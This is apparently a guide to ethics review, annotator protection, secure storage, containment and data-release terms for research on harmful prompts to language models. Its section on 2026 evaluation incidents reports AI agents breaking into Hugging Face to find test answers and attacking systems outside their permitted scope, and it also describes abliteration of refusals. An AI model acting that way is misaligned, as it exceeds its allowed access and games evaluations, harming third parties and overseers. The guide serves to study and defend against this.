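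Applicants for European Union research grants must complete an ethics self-assessment that asks about personal data and AI, and experts may then examine the proposal. For other work, the rules differ between countries and universities. Sri Ramulu and colleagues note that some researchers outside the United States have no ethics board to ask. Nine of the papers in their review reported that the researchers had wanted an ethics review but had no access to one.

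US and EU rules also treat personal data differently. A forum post under someone's real name is usually not "private" under the Common Rule, because anyone can read it, but it is still personal data under the GDPR. The same dataset can therefore fall outside an American IRB's remit and still require a data-protection assessment in Berlin.

### Committees for dangerous biological research

Biosafety committees know more about pathogens than an IRB does, but their rules are about laboratories, so a team that only asks a model about pathogens may fall outside them.

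US policy on dual-use biology has changed twice in quick succession. A 2024 policy on risky research with pathogens was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, an executive order gave the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy 120 days to revise or replace it (Congressional Research Service, *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*). The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, is dated 20 July 2026, more than ten months after that deadline.

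The new policy bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which means work that makes a biological agent more harmful in specified ways and could have serious consequences for society. If a project might meet that definition, it goes through these steps:

1. The lead researcher and a committee at the university, called an institutional review entity, carry out an initial risk-benefit analysis before applying for money.
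2. If a federal agency is considering the proposal, they write a full assessment and a plan to reduce the risks.
3. A single national body, independent of the applicants, reviews the plan and makes a recommendation to the agency, normally within 90 days.
4. If the agency funds the work, the university's committee checks at least once a year that the researchers are following the plan.

The university committee must have at least five members with expertise in the life sciences. Universities have until 16 January 2027 to set one up, so some may not have one yet.

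The White House policy on high-risk life sciences research does not prohibit purely computational work, even if it designs new forms of biological agents, unless it involves a country, institution or person on a government list of concern. The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to physically make or modify the agent. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) contrasts this with the administration's warnings that AI could help people synthesise pathogens. For now, the government plans only an interagency group to monitor work that combines AI and biology.

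The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) had proposed going further, with Congress extending dual-use oversight to computer-only research and private companies. The case for this is stronger than the policy's wording suggests, because the U.S. government lists an information hazard among the serious consequences it wants to prevent, and a model's correct instructions for making a pathogen more transmissible would be one. Yet under the policy, a researcher who obtains those instructions needs no review until somebody proposes to follow them.

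Ordinary biosafety committees won't cover this research. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) describes them as one of the three pillars of oversight in biomedical research, alongside IRBs and animal-care committees. The August draft would widen their remit from genetic material to biohazards in general. But NIH (2026) limits it to biomedical research "in laboratory settings", so a language model on a university server would not count as a biohazard.

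A team that plans to generate completions about pathogens should still ask a member of one of these committees for informal advice. Computer scientists may not be able to tell whether a completion is nonsense or a working method, so the team should identify someone who can before generating any.

### Review inside companies

The Common Rule seldom applies to companies that pay for their own research. One industry researcher told Sri Ramulu and colleagues that companies don't usually have an ethics department to contact, and that a project got IRB review only because university partners arranged it. Another called academia overly cautious and industry "dramatically under-cautious". These are individual impressions, and some companies do more.

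Facebook published an account of its procedure for reviewing research in 2016, two years after an outcry over an experiment that changed what nearly 700,000 people saw in their news feeds. A manager with relevant expertise considered each proposal and passed difficult ones to a wider group that included legal and policy staff. A published procedure lets outsiders see which projects get a review, but the reviewers are still not independent because the company employs them.

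AI companies also have internal bodies that assess dangerous capabilities, such as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group. Their main documented task is to judge whether a model and its safeguards are safe enough, not whether an experiment is fair to the people who read its results. A university team with a company partner should find out which projects the company's reviewers must see, whether those reviewers can stop a project, and whether they will put their decision in writing. If the answers are vague, the university's IRB should review any part of the work that involves people.

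### Whether this research needs its own committee

In practice, research without human subjects rarely goes before a committee. Sri Ramulu and colleagues examined 1,154 security papers. Of the 116 that involved human subjects, 99 mentioned a review board's approval, compared with 52 (5%) of the other 1,038. Many of those 1,038 papers were harmless mathematics, but the group would also include work on attacks that could hurt thousands of people.

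People who want a specialist committee argue that IRBs lack the knowledge to notice such harm. *Knowledge-Base Practicality for Cybersecurity Research Ethics Evaluation* (2020) reports that many IRBs have little experience of computing research and often exempt it from review. In *Navigating the Ethics of Internet Measurement* (2025), a case study of researchers in the EU, one participant recalled a project that used people's browsers to test whether blocked websites would load. The board considered the usual risks of psychological research but missed the danger that people under repressive governments might seem to have sought out banned material.

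Adding an expert would help in some cases, but not all. Another participant in the same study pointed out that even measurement researchers have trouble judging some cases, so it is unclear how a board would do better. The board also depends on what researchers tell it. One researcher who spoke to Sri Ramulu et al. had seen colleagues give an IRB as little information as possible to get an easy approval.

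More review also takes time and money. Researchers in the same interviews described waiting three months for an IRB's reply and having no funds for an external board. Some saw approval as compliance with a federal rule, which may not match what their own field considers ethical. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* cites several studies in which IRBs reached very different outcomes, though surveys suggest that people generally find IRBs useful and necessary. A new committee could easily have the same delays and inconsistency.

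Security researchers have proposed sharing ethics review between institutions. Many whom Sri Ramulu and colleagues interviewed supported a field-wide body that could advise teams while they were designing a study. Some wanted it to approve designs in advance, as happens in psychology, and others wanted it only to give advice. Nobody knew who would staff or fund it.

*Reflection, Education, Consistency* (2026) asked participants about a single ethics board for the four leading security conferences. They liked the idea but expected practical difficulties. They also discussed including philosophers and sociologists, who might not share the field's vocabulary or technical knowledge. USENIX Security paired philosophers with technical reviewers in 2025, and two participants said it worked well. A shared board could make ethics review more consistent across conferences. But conference boards see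 finished papers, so they can prevent harm from publication but not from the experiment.

Requiring committee review for every study of harmful prompts would be a mistake, because a team that records activations from public prompts could wait months for a review with almost nothing to find. There is a much better case for early advice on removing a model's safeguards, generating answers about weapons that could kill many people, or testing new jailbreaks on services the public uses. A university could ask three or four people, including a subject expert and somebody from outside the department, to give this advice within two weeks. The evidence for even this arrangement is thin. It consists mostly of interviews and well-known failures, and it doesn't show how much harm a specialist panel would have prevented.

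Some alignment researchers have suggested IRB-like review on behalf of the AI systems under experiment. They think that future systems, and perhaps some present ones, might have interests that an experiment could harm, and that a record of fair treatment might make a misaligned system more willing to cooperate with people. Reviewers could ask researchers to monitor a model's activations for signs of distress, to avoid offering it deals they don't intend to honour, or to let it refuse a small share of experiments. A general right of refusal would be risky, since a misaligned model could refuse the tests that would reveal its misalignment. The proposal is tentative, and its supporters do not insist that review be compulsory. Research on harmful prompts would be an obvious candidate for such review, because it repeatedly prompts models to do what their training discourages.

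### The enquiry the example team sends

The example team should write to its IRB before it hires anyone. It describes the larger version of the study, with the 200 completions, because that is the version about which there is some doubt:

> We plan to study whether a language model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes a prompt, differ between harmful and harmless requests. We will run 2,000 prompts from public benchmarks through Olmo 3 on a computer that we control, and save the activations. Half of the prompts ask for help with harmful acts such as fraud, harassment or making weapons. We have left out all requests about child abuse and all posts by identifiable people. We will also generate 200 answers to the harmful prompts, and two paid annotators from outside the team will mark each answer as harmful or harmless. Some of the answers may be offensive or describe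 violence. We will use the annotators' verdicts to check the benchmarks' labels, and will report how often they agree. We will collect no information about the annotators except what we need to pay them. Could you tell us in writing whether this is human-subjects research, and whether the annotators are subjects? If it is not, does another university committee review risks to the annotators or the risk that someone misuses our results? Which changes to the plan would require us to write to you again?

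The IRB will probably reply that the study is not human-subjects research. The prompts and activations contain no private information about identifiable people, and the annotators are judging text. The annotators' rate of agreement measures how reliable the labels are. A cautious board might disagree, because the federal definition does not mention annotators, and the team should follow its own board's decision.

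The team may get a less useful answer when it asks about other committees, since many universities have none for this purpose. It should keep the IRB's reply and describe it accurately, as a decision that the study is outside the IRB's remit rather than an approval. USENIX Security does not treat even approval as sufficient.

Suppose the team also asks each annotator to rate their own distress from 1 to 10 after every 20 completions, and plans to publish whether distressed annotators mark more answers as harmful. The annotators are now human subjects, because the team is obtaining information about them by interacting with them, so the team must stop and write to the IRB again.

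The study is unlikely to be exempt. One exempt category covers "benign behavioral interventions", but the MRCT Center points out that researchers must have no reason to think subjects will find the intervention offensive, and this team has good reason to think they will. The board can use expedited review if it accepts that the completions are no worse than what people often see online. But if the completions include detailed violence, nearly seven hours of reading them may well exceed minimal risk and require review at a full board meeting.

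The board will also want a consent form and a plan for the distress ratings. With only two annotators, colleagues could easily guess whose ratings the paper describes, and two people are too few to support a general finding about distress. The board might reasonably suggest recruiting more annotators or dropping the question about distress.

The team could still ask the annotators how they are coping without making them research subjects, if it asks only to look after them. The annotators would read the same 200 completions in either version of the study, so the team should protect them whatever the IRB decides.

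## Protecting readers, storing the material and containing the experiment

The example team's two annotators will each spend nearly seven hours reading a model's answers to requests about fraud, harassment and weapons. The team will also hold files that could do harm elsewhere and run a model that nobody outside the laboratory is monitoring. This section begins with protections for the annotators because those have the weakest supporting evidence.

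### What reading harmful material does to people

Most of the evidence comes from content moderators, who review harmful posts for online platforms. In *I've Seen Enough*, Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025) surveyed 166 moderators working for international contractors. They also compared 19 American moderators with 26 people in technical support and data labelling. On a questionnaire, about 26% of the moderators in each sample scored high enough for probable post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). But when trained interviewers assessed the 19 Americans, only one met the criteria for current PTSD. They also found a current mood disorder in three of the moderators and in none of the comparison group. The work seems to carry a risk, but the questionnaire figures probably overstate how many moderators have PTSD.

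Spence and DeMarco (2025) surveyed 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at one company for *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*. About a quarter reported moderate to severe distress. Moderators who saw distressing content every day scored about 4.5 points higher on a 40-point distress scale than those who saw it weekly or monthly. Gauthier and colleagues found no clear effect of hours per day, but most of their moderators spent about four hours or less on such content, so there was little variation from which to detect one. In both of Gauthier and colleagues' samples, a poorer workplace culture was associated with more severe depression. Neither study assessed people before they took the job, so neither can show that the job caused the distress.

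There is much less evidence about red-teamers, who try to make a model produce harmful text. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) argues that red-teaming differs from moderation because red-teamers have to act as a malicious user and succeed only when the model writes something bad. It cites interviews from *AURA* (Zhang, Amores and colleagues, 2024), which suggest that the better people were at red-teaming, the worse they felt about themselves, though only seven of the 22 people interviewed did any red-teaming. It also cites a survey in which 93.1% of moderators had moderate to severe distress. Spence and DeMarco give 34.6% for earlier research, so a team should check the higher figure before putting it in an ethics application.

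Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, measured how a single red-teaming session affected 20 people from regional South Korean universities, who spent up to 45 minutes trying to make chatbots produce stereotypes about people like them. Distress and negative feelings rose sharply, with effects of about one standard deviation, while individual self-esteem did not change significantly. Five participants reacted badly enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support, yet 14 said the session was too short. The study had no comparison group, and it took its final measurements straight after the task, so it doesn't show how long the distress lasted.

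Reactions also depend on the task. Reviewers in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), an early Anthropic study, generally said they enjoyed the work. The example team's annotators will read far less than a moderator does and will not have to provoke the model, so their risk is probably modest. However, Kim and colleagues' results are a good reason not to assume that a short task is harmless.

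### Which safeguards have evidence behind them

Warnings are the most common safeguard, although *Worker Discretion Advised* (2025) reports that people doing small online tasks often get little or no warning. Warnings do not seem to make the material less upsetting. *The use of trigger warnings on social media* describes six experiments in which they had no meaningful effect on students, helpful or harmful. *Student reactions to traumatic material in literature* describes a study in which 123 students read a passage about physical and sexual assault. Their distress was highest right after reading and lower two days later, whichever kind of warning they had received.

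The better reason to give a warning is that it lets people refuse. It should therefore name the topics the material covers and reach annotators before they accept the job. Kim and colleagues also screened applicants for symptoms of trauma, turned away seven, and gave them information about counselling. A computer science group should not attempt this screening without a psychologist, but it can invite applicants to withdraw without giving a reason.

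A right to skip items is of little use to annotators who lose pay by skipping. The Anthropic study recommended paying for time instead of quotas, because strict quotas add stress, and Kim and colleagues promised full payment to anyone who stopped early. Hourly rates in recent studies are modest. *Directed Social Regard* (2026) paid four temporary workers $15 an hour to annotate potentially toxic texts for about 20 hours a week over eight weeks. *Activating the Annotator* (2026) paid 15 to 20 Canadian dollars an hour. Its annotators discussed potentially hateful posts and sometimes disclosed discrimination they had suffered, so the researchers limited the length of each conversation and ended it with a wind-down step.

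*Building Arabic NLP from the Ground Up* (2026) recommends limiting daily exposure to difficult material and sharing it across a team. Spence and DeMarco found that daily exposure was associated with more distress, which gives some support to limits, but nobody has established a safe number of harmful texts per day. Sharing the work reduces each person's load but exposes more people to the material, so hiring ten annotators instead of two would be hard to justify for 200 completions.

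The evidence on counselling is mixed. In Spence and DeMarco's survey, moderators who used their employer's wellbeing service had fewer symptoms of secondary trauma than those who did not, but the two groups did not differ significantly in general distress. Moderators who worried about confidentiality did worse on every measure. Distress may have caused the worry, but choosing a counsellor who does not report to the supervisor takes little effort.

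The evidence for resilience training has a similar problem. *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* (Savio, Balammal and colleagues, 2025) followed 311 moderators whose employer, TaskUs, offered them a training programme. Secondary traumatic stress did not change significantly over the study, while burnout rose slightly. The programme may have prevented harm, but the study had no comparison group, only 131 people provided data at the last stage, and the researchers worked for TaskUs.

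Pendse and colleagues suggest other measures borrowed from acting, therapy and war photography. Red-teamers could talk through a session afterwards, use a separate computer profile for hostile role-play, or alternate between kinds of work. These measures are easy enough to try, but nobody has tested them on red-teamers, so a paper should not present them as proven protection.

Automated grading protects readers most directly, because they cannot be distressed by text they don't read. People still have to check a sample, and the team has to protect the ungraded text as carefully as before.

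### The DANGERLENS annotation task

The DANGERLENS study combined several of these measures. Yang and colleagues used a language model to judge whether words recovered from activations were hazardous. Their comparison of readout methods alone involved about 1.8 million relevance labels, which would have taken people about 5,000 hours at ten seconds each.

The researchers therefore asked people only to check a sample. The study had ethics approval, and an outside provider recruited two trained annotators, obtained their informed consent and paid them above the local minimum wage. Each item contained a harmful request and one word, and the annotator decided whether the word itself named something concretely harmful. They did not have to read the model's full answers, which further limited their exposure.

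The written instructions listed the subjects the material covered, including suicide, sexual exploitation and hate. Annotators had no time limit, could take breaks at any time, and could enter SKIP and a reason if an item was too distressing. The instructions also told them not to answer the requests or share the material. An accompanying note advised working in batches to manage fatigue.

This is a good protocol for a small task, but two details need improvement. One annotator rated 700 items and the other only 100, so one person had most of the exposure. They could have rated 400 each with the same overlap. Seven people also worked on quality control and acceptance review, and a handling plan should give them the same warning and right to stop as the annotators. A team that copies the SKIP rule should accept "too distressing" as a complete reason, and should report how many items people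 skipped, because the worst items may be missing from the results.

### Storing the files

Separate folders with separate access lists can limit each person to the files their work requires. The example team's annotators need the completions but not the activations. A student training a probe can work from activations and labels without seeing the completions. A single shared folder is convenient, but it lets everyone who needs one file open all of them.

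Saving only the last token's activations takes about 0.52 GB (2,000 prompts × 32 layers × 4,096 values × 2 bytes). Saving every token, at 60 tokens per prompt, would take about 31 GB. The smaller file is quicker to back up and takes less space, but it does little to prevent theft, since either version fits on a memory stick. The greater benefit is that a thief probably couldn't recover the exact prompt from the last token alone, only its topic and some of its wording. Once the team has chosen its best layer, it can discard the other 31 and keep about 16 MB.

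File size doesn't reliably indicate how dangerous a file is. The most sensitive material in the study is a set of two hundred answers of 300 words each. They take up about 0.4 MB, less than a thousandth of the smaller activation file, so anyone could attach them to an email. If the team had made an altered checkpoint, it would need even stricter protection.

Yang and colleagues recommend access controls, logs, retention procedures and institutional review for places that hold such material. A log should record who opened which file and when, without copying the text. The team can identify files by a hash, a short code computed from a file's contents, as Yang and colleagues did for their checkpoints. The team should also look for unintended copies, because programming notebooks save whatever they display, error reports can include the text that caused the error, and some experiment-tracking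 tools upload sample outputs to a company's servers.

Deciding how long to keep the material is harder than deciding who can access it. Many universities and funders require researchers to keep data for years so that others can check the results, but it is safest to delete harmful completions as soon as possible. The conflict is small for activations because the prompts and the model are public, so anyone can recompute the activations from the code and a list of prompts. The completions are harder to replace because the annotators judged those exact words. The team should keep them only as long as the university requires, and should record the deletion date before generating any.

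Deleting a file from a laptop doesn't delete its backups or synchronised cloud copies. A team should therefore encrypt each folder before the first backup and store the key separately. On the deletion date, the team destroys every copy of the key, which makes all remaining copies of the folder unreadable. This fails if somebody saved an unencrypted copy or if the backup system kept the key. A team that rents a cloud machine should also delete its stored disk images, since these can outlast the machine.

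### Why tools change the risk

A forward pass multiplies and adds numbers and returns the results. It cannot send an email or open a web page. If the model then generates a computer command, that command is only text until a person or program runs it.

An agent includes a program that acts on a model's output. The program gives the model a task and a list of tools, searches the model's output for a request to use one, carries out the request, and adds the result to the text for the next forward pass. This cycle can repeat thousands of times without anyone approving the steps. The program's network connections, accounts and tools determine what the agent can affect, so containment has to limit them.

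Opening a model file can be risky even for a team that only records activations, because some older file formats can run hidden code. The team should choose a format that stores only numbers and get the file from the model's original publisher.

### The evaluation incidents of 2026

Several organisations learned in 2026 that their containment was weaker than they had thought. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that, during an internal test of hacking ability, its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test. OpenAI had reduced the models' tendency to refuse such work and switched off the classifiers that normally block it. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), the agents carried out tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend.

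Two more cases came to light within weeks. Both occurred in tests by outside evaluators, and OpenAI described them in August. The UK AI Security Institute had given agents internet access so that they could download tools. It named the systems they were allowed to attack, but did not explain how they should use the open internet. It later identified 19 events outside the intended limits, two of which involved an OpenAI model. The test began on 25 July, monitoring detected the activity on 28 July, and staff contained it within about an hour. Testers at Irregular, a security company, told models that they had no internet access when they did, and a model attacked a real website as if it were part of the exercise.

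OpenAI responded to the Hugging Face break-in with stricter controls on its research infrastructure and accepted that these would slow research. It also deactivated and encrypted an unreleased prototype involved in the attack, and restricted researchers' access to it. For outside tests, OpenAI said it would review how it agrees on their scope, approves internet access, handles passwords, monitors activity and decides when to stop. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* adds plans for regular security testing and a stronger, more centralised incident response process. It also concludes that the safeguards in OpenAI's public products would have detected the attack as unsafe. Even when a test needs a model that does not refuse, researchers can still use a monitor that alerts a person.

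According to OpenAI, another laboratory's models accounted for the other 17 events at the UK AI Security Institute, and Irregular reported related incidents with models from other laboratories in the same testing environment. Testers can lower the risk of such incidents by cutting off live internet access. This makes some tests less realistic, but it is much easier to verify than an instruction to the model.

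All these cases involved agents with tools, so they give little reason to object to an activation study on a disconnected machine. They would be relevant if the example team later tested whether harmful prompts lead a model to misuse email or run commands. The team should then use simulated tools, as the PRISM study did, on a separate network with no real passwords. Someone with the authority to stop the test should watch it, and nobody should leave it running over a weekend.

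### A handling plan for the example study

The reading limits in the one-page plan below are cautious guesses, since no research gives exact ones. At 20 completions per sitting, each sitting lasts about 40 minutes, and the work takes at least five days.

| Subject | Rule |
|---|---|
| Responsibility | One named researcher keeps the plan, with a deputy. Either can stop the study. |
| Prompts | The whole team can read them. Keep the list of prompt identifiers after publication. |
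| Activations | Save the last token only, in an encrypted folder open to the two researchers who train probes. Delete 30 days after publication. |
| Completions | Keep all 200 in a separate encrypted folder. One researcher and the two annotators can read them, on a laboratory machine. Destroy the key on the date set by the university's retention rules. |
| Verdicts | Store under code numbers, apart from the annotators' names and payment details. |
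| Checkpoints | Use the original model only. Making an altered checkpoint requires a new plan. |
| Annotators | Send a specific warning before they accept. Pay by the hour, including breaks and skipped items. Allow two sittings a day at most. Offer a confidential contact outside the team. |
| Researchers | Apply the same warning, limits and right to stop to anyone on the team who reads completions, including students. |
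| Machine | Download the model, then disconnect the network before the first run. Store no passwords for other services. Give the model no tools, and never run code from a completion. |
| Copies | Turn off cloud synchronisation. Back up encrypted folders only. |
| Monthly check | Compare the access lists with the current team, read the logs and search for stray copies. |
| Incidents | Stop the run, disconnect the machine, keep the logs and tell the responsible researcher the same day. |

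The responsible researcher should speak to each annotator after the first sitting, at the end and a week later. These conversations are for the annotators' welfare, so the team should not analyse them as data.

If the reading is troubling an annotator, the first signs may appear in their work. They might start skipping far more items, give verdicts too quickly to have read the text, or stop replying to messages. If nobody ever skips anything, the responsible researcher should ask whether people feel free to skip. A student who reads 100 completions in one night to meet a conference deadline has broken the reading limits, even if they volunteered.

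The usual warning sign in file storage is a small exception that becomes permanent. Someone pastes a striking completion into a group chat, a former student still has access, or the team keeps data past its deletion date because it might be useful later. The team can test its deletion procedure early by encrypting a harmless file, letting the system back it up, destroying the key and then trying to recover the file. If anyone can recover it, the procedure will not work for the completions either.

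Any outgoing traffic from a machine that should be offline is reason enough to stop the experiment. Most likely a colleague reconnected the machine to install software, but the team should still find the cause before the next run, because the plan relies on the machine being offline.

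## Writing a restricted-use statement and choosing what to release

When the experiment ends, the example team will hold a list of prompts, 200 completions, the annotators' verdicts, half a gigabyte of activations, a probe and some code. Other researchers will need some of these files to check the results. The team cannot take back a file once someone has copied it, so it should decide what to release before it submits the paper.

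### Open, gated, on request or withheld

In an open release, anyone can download the file, usually under a standard licence. With gated access, people must accept terms or fill in a form before they can download it. A team that releases a file on request keeps it off the web and decides on each request individually. A team that withholds a file can still describe it and publish totals.

Open release is common even for material that sounds dangerous. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026) reviewed thirteen collections of prompts that ask for malicious code and found that all were fully open when first released. The review calls this a notable gap because an access restriction is one of the few obstacles to copying such collections in bulk.

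The word "gated" covers very different arrangements. *SynthForensics* (2026), a collection of AI-generated videos of people, grants access automatically when a user accepts the terms. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reports that users often get access to gated models on Hugging Face simply by agreeing to share a username and email address. *BabelFake* (2026), a collection of real and faked recordings, will have stricter rules. It will be open only to verified researchers at academic institutions who accept a data-use agreement, and its maintainers will record every request and recipient.

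An automatic gate is still useful because it shows each user the terms and gives the team a list of accounts to contact if something goes wrong. But it doesn't check anyone's identity or purpose, so someone who plans to misuse the material can sign up with a new email address and get access as quickly as a researcher.

If two access requests arrive each week and checking each requester takes 20 minutes, someone spends about 35 hours a year on the checks. Someone must also keep doing them after the student who built the dataset has graduated. A team that cannot promise this should either release the file openly or withhold it, because if nobody reads the requests, researchers cannot get a file that is described as available on request.

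### Deciding file by file

For each file, the team should ask what it would let an outsider do that they cannot do already, and what other researchers could not check without it. The answers often differ between files in the same project. In *Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety*, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2025) built safeguards for AI systems that write long research reports. They release their code, rules, evaluation tools and labelled test questions. Depending on the balance of risk and benefit, they restrict access to or withhold jailbreak templates that people could abuse, raw copies of web pages and models that mainly produce unsafe text.

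Prompts from public benchmarks rarely need a second release. The team can publish the prompts' identifiers with its own labels, and readers can get the text from the original source. *Harm or Humor* (2026), a collection of offensive jokes and images, uses this method for images from another dataset that requires a signed agreement. It includes only the new annotations and metadata for those images and refers readers to the original owners' request form, so anyone who wants the images must still sign the agreement.

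Newly written jailbreaks need more care, because releasing them would add to the public supply. The team could openly release a harmless sample that shows the format and restrict access to the rest. *AuditRepairBench* (2026), which contains records of AI agents repairing software, has a similar split between an open "Lite" subset and full records under controlled access.

Completions usually deserve stricter controls than anything except altered checkpoints. *BELLS-O* (2026), a test of systems that supervise language models, comes with four datasets, and its ethics checklist identifies the one containing harmful model responses as the most sensitive. All four still have gated access on the same platform. A research team could reasonably check applicants for the responses more carefully than applicants for the requests.

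Researchers can also sort completions by how much they disclose. In *BioDisclose*, Zhu, Liu and Gu (2026) sent 480 prompts about dangerous or unethical biomedical work to five commercial models. They graded the 2,400 answers on four levels: L0 for a refusal, L1 for general concepts, L2 for specific technical details and L3 for a complete procedure. Under their release plan, L0 and L1 answers can generally be released after routine screening, L2 answers may need redaction, and complete L3 answers are excluded from any unrestricted release.

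At the published rates, about 1,530 answers fall into the first group, 810 into the second and 57 into the third. The plan therefore fully withholds only about 2% of the answers and lets other researchers see most of what the models wrote.

This depends on accurate grading. Zhu and colleagues checked their automatic grader against human judgements of 250 answers. It caught 91.1% of the answers that people placed at L2 or above, so it put about one in eleven of these detailed answers in the group that needs only routine screening. Someone who knows the subject should therefore read the answers graded below L2 before they are released. Researchers can release the grades separately from the answers, which lets others repeat the statistics without handling the text.

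Activations need the same protection as their prompts, and there is little reason to publish them if anyone can recompute them.

A probe is usually safe to release, and other researchers need it to test the main result. The exception is a probe that guards a live service, because an attacker with a copy could keep rewording a request offline until the probe missed it. Code is also safe to release in most studies, unless it automates an attack that others would find hard to build. Checkpoints without safeguards should normally stay with the team, even if other laboratories then have to make their own.

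### Three approaches to restricted access

*A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* (Young and Moody, 2026) combines four public benchmarks into a bank of 1,554 requests for malicious software. Five language models labelled each prompt, by majority vote, as asking for working code or only for information. The labels and code will be open under the MIT licence when the final paper appears. The prompt text will be gated on Hugging Face, where "bona fide researchers" can request access for defensive work.

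The BioDisclose plan divides the material by sensitivity. The open part includes shortened descriptions of the 24 scenarios, prompt templates with the dangerous details removed, the grading rules and the overall results. Researchers who need the full prompts or the most serious answers must explain their purpose, intended use, data-handling plan and institutional affiliation. They may receive only the smallest subset that answers their question. This is a good rule, but the access policy names no reviewer and sets no deadline for decisions.

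Datasets about human trafficking have stricter terms because they concern real people. *MATCHED* (Saxena, 2024) describes 27,619 texts and 55,115 images from online escort advertisements, collected for research on linking advertisements by the same author. A later thesis, *Connecting online criminal behavior with machine learning* (Saxena, 2026), warns that errors in such work could lead to wrongful accusations and privacy violations. The full dataset stays on Maastricht University's servers. Applicants must sign a non-disclosure agreement and a data transfer agreement, and follow guidelines from the university's ethics committee.

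To use the dataset *Indicators of Sex Trafficking in Online Escort Ads, 7 U.S. states, 2013-2020*, a researcher must complete a restricted data use agreement, give a reason, and obtain either approval from their own IRB or a notice of exemption.

Requiring IRB approval suits data about people, but would work badly for harmful prompts, which usually fall outside an IRB's remit. If the dataset's owner insists on approval, honest applicants cannot qualify. The owner could instead accept a notice that no review is needed, but this would show only that the applicant asked. A letter from a head of department who agrees to answer for the applicant's conduct would be more useful.

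### What each clause should do

A restricted-use statement should begin with a list of permitted purposes. "Research only" is too vague, since a person developing a new attack can call their work research. Young and Moody allow three uses: measuring how often models refuse, improving safety training, and studying the internal patterns that produce refusals. They ask users who are unsure whether a use is allowed to write to them first.

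It is hard to write a ban that matches their third permitted use. They exclude fine-tuning or otherwise training a model to produce more malicious code. But a companion study uses the bank to find refusal directions, the patterns in activations associated with refusing, for research on "abliteration". Abliteration removes such a pattern so that the model stops refusing. A user could argue that this involves no training and so is allowed, although the resulting model may write malware on demand. The clause should ban making such a model by any method and specify whether there is an exception for researchers who make one privately for study.

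A ban on training "harmful models" can also be too broad. Haselhorst and colleagues, for example, trained models with harmful hidden behaviour to test a method of detecting it. A better clause would allow such work with written permission but prohibit releasing the checkpoints.

A clause on eligible users that requires a university address is easy to apply, but it unfairly excludes many competent people. Khatri and colleagues were one company researcher and two independent researchers, so this rule would have excluded all three. A dataset's owner could instead ask applicants to prove their identity, show earlier work and name someone who will vouch for them.

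A data-handling plan is informative, but a language model can write a convincing one in seconds, so the reviewer should also contact the applicant through an address on the website of the applicant's organisation.

A ban on redistribution should cover more than the original file. BioDisclose's terms also prohibit users from reproducing sensitive content in public outputs, so they can't print a dangerous answer in an appendix. For activation research, the clause should explicitly cover any file from which a reader could recover the text. Otherwise a user could keep the prompts private but publish activations for every token, and others might use those to reconstruct the prompts exactly.

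The handling clause can require the same precautions as the team's own plan. It should also specify whether users may send the text to a commercial model for grading, because the model's provider may keep a copy.

Withdrawal has two meanings, and the statement should deal with both. The team may need to end a user's access, or it may need to remove part of the data from everyone's copy. *BabelFake* has a clear procedure for the second case:

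1. A participant asks the maintainers to remove their data.
2. The maintainers delete the recordings, the associated metadata and every fake made from that person's face or voice.
3. They notify everyone who has received the dataset, and the agreement requires those users to delete their copies of the participant's data.
4. Later versions leave the participant out.

The maintainers acknowledge that they cannot recall distributed copies. The log of recipients matters because without it, an owner would not know whom to notify.

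The people who wrote the source material may also object. Young and Moody promise to acknowledge an upstream author's removal request within five business days and to remove the prompt text within 30 days, but they will keep the labels and identifiers. They also plan to give the maintainers of the four source benchmarks 14 days to review the release before access opens. This is sensible because an objection is much easier to handle before anyone has downloaded the data.

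Finally, users need somewhere to report errors and misuse. A shared email address is better than a student's personal one, which may stop working after graduation. The statement should also name an office that will take over handling reports if the research group closes.

### Licences that contradict the restrictions

Many teams publish a dataset under an open licence, then add a list of prohibited uses that can contradict the licence.

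In *ALTO*, Zhang, Nyagwencha and colleagues (2026) released 3,022 online texts in Arabic, French and Swahili, annotated for abuse directed at women. Their useful precautions included replacing user tags and links and leaving out content labelled as doxxing (exposing someone's private details). The dataset has a CC BY licence, and users must agree to its intended purpose before downloading it. Zhang and colleagues also "strictly prohibit" using it to train harmful generative models.

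CC BY is a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone copy, adapt and share material for any purpose, including training harmful models, as long as they give credit. Someone who clicks "agree" on extra terms that ban harmful training may have made a separate contract with the publisher, which a court might enforce. But if that person passes a copy to a friend, as CC BY allows, the friend receives the CC BY permissions directly from the original publisher without agreeing to the extra terms. The ban therefore doesn't reliably bind people who get the data from someone else.

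A publisher cannot easily correct an overly permissive Creative Commons licence later, because these licences are irrevocable for people who comply with them. A new version can have stricter terms, but anyone who already has the old version can keep sharing it. A research team can license its own annotations, but it probably does not own the copyright in posts it collected from social media.

It would be cleaner to put the annotations under CC BY and the texts under a separate agreement with no open licence. The team would then have to say plainly that the texts are not open data. Some catalogues make this harder. One lists MATCHED as "open access", even though the dataset requires two signed agreements. The label presumably refers to the public description and sample file, but someone filtering a search by it would not know this.

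The malicious-code bank has two licence problems. Young and Moody describe two of their sources, AdvBench and CySecBench, as MIT-licensed and redistribute those prompts on the same terms. They also prohibit harmful uses even where the licence technically permits them, so a user could cite the MIT terms in response. The other two sources, RMCBench and MalwareBench, supplied 793 of the 1,554 prompts (51%) and had no explicit licence. Young and Moody include these prompts under a "fair-use" interpretation, which relies on American copyright law and may not hold in other countries.

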